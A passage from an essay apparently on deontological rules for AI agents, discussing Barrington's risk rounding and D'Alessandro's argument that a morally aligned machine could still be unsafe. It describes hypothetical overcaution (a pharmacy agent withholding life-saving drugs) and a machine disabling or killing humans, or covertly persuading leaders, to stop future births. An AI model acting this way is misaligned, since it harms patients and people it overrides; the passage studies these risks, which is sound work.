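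Rounding small risks to zero can lead to strange choices. Barrington imagines Ronnie, who has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. Ronnie points a revolver at Amber, and one of its hundred chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber comes up, pulling the trigger will kill Amber but save many people. If any other chamber comes up, it will only frighten her. If Ronnie knows whether the loaded chamber will come up, he ought not to pull the trigger in either case. But if he doesn't know, and his 1 percent risk of killing rounds to zero, the small chance of saving many people may mean that he should pull it. Barrington argues that a system with this pattern of choices could still pursue its goals effectively.

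Barrington suggests that a system could deal with small risks that add up by rounding more finely after it has already taken some risks. A pharmacy agent that did this over millions of decisions might become so cautious that it stopped releasing drugs.

### Why a deontological machine could be dangerous

Barrington proposes prohibitions on particular acts. D'Alessandro considers machines with a whole deontological morality, and argues that such machines need not be safe. He calls a machine morally aligned only if plausible moral rules guide its behavior, and safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger people. An abusive chatbot that can talk only to a few thick-skinned researchers is safe but not morally aligned. Conversely, a machine could follow a respectable moral theory and still threaten humanity.

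Many deontologists think the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons to benefit them. But creating a person causes all the pains in her life as well as the pleasures, so a machine that applied this principle strictly would conclude that having children is wrong unless the pleasures are vastly greater. The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill point out that many everyday acts slightly alter the timing of conceptions, and therefore which people will exist and suffer. They use this to challenge deontologists, not to recommend inactivity, but a machine might conclude that it should do as little as possible.

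D'Alessandro describes two ways such a machine could be dangerous, even though we might expect its constraints to stop it from killing people to prevent them from having children. First, it might expect people to use it later to create enormous numbers of new people, for example by settling other planets. If it thinks, as some deontologists do, that it may commit a smaller wrong now to avoid committing greater wrongs later, it might disable or kill us before that happens. Second, it might do nothing it considers wrong but still want everyone else to stop having children. If it were superhumanly persuasive, it might need to convince only a few powerful leaders, who could then persuade or force the rest of us.

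Some other versions of deontology have a different problem, which is that they deny that a million deaths are worse than one. A machine that followed such a theory might have to toss a weighted coin to decide whether all of humanity dies or only half, with a one in three chance of extinction.

These arguments assume that the machine would do whatever its moral theory recommended. Most people who discovered that their theory recommended extinction would conclude that the theory was flawed. D'Alessandro replies that we cannot rely on a machine to do the same. Language models may be less rigid than he fears, because they have learned from a great deal of ordinary human judgement. But this is not a strong assurance, since their values can change unexpectedly, as GPT-4o's did.

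A less dramatic version of the problem could arise in the pharmacy. An agent that cares far more about not causing harm than about helping might withhold a drug that would save ten patients because it could poison one. The ten patients would die, but the agent would have harmed nobody by its own standards.

D'Alessandro doubts that adding an absolute rule against catastrophic harm would be an easy remedy. If the machine's morality required it to promote extinction and the rule forbade this, it is unclear what the machine would do. A simple limit on risk also would not help it choose between two forbidden options, such as causing a thousand deaths and causing extinction. Barrington's method helps with that choice because it ranks forbidden options by their expected harm. The conflict between the rule and the machine's morality is less of a worry for a pharmacy agent, which can follow a few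 narrow prohibitions without a complete moral theory.

### How built-in rules differ from constraints

A speed limiter can hold a lorry to 90 kilometres an hour even when going faster would let it escape a landslide. Engineers fit the limiter because it prevents more deaths than it causes, and they should replace it if they find something safer. The rule against using reserved doses is similar. It is absolute for the agent, but the designers may revise it if another rule would protect patients better, which they could not do with a moral constraint.

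A rule that looks like a constraint may need a different justification when a machine follows it. The constitution in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* justifies its Article IX, the ban on breaking constraints to prevent violations by others, on the ground that an agent should keep its own moral agency untainted. That justification fails if the system has no moral agency. But designers could still have a practical reason to include the rule. If a system were willing to break rules to prevent worse violations, anybody could manipulate it by inventing a threat.

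Breaking a built-in rule also does not by itself wrong anyone. A drug cabinet that opens for the wrong prescription has malfunctioned, but it has not wronged the patient whose medicine was inside. People, however, can wrong patients by what they do to the rule. Designers who switched it off to make the agent faster, knowing that patients' lives depended on it, would wrong those patients even if the agent never took another dose.
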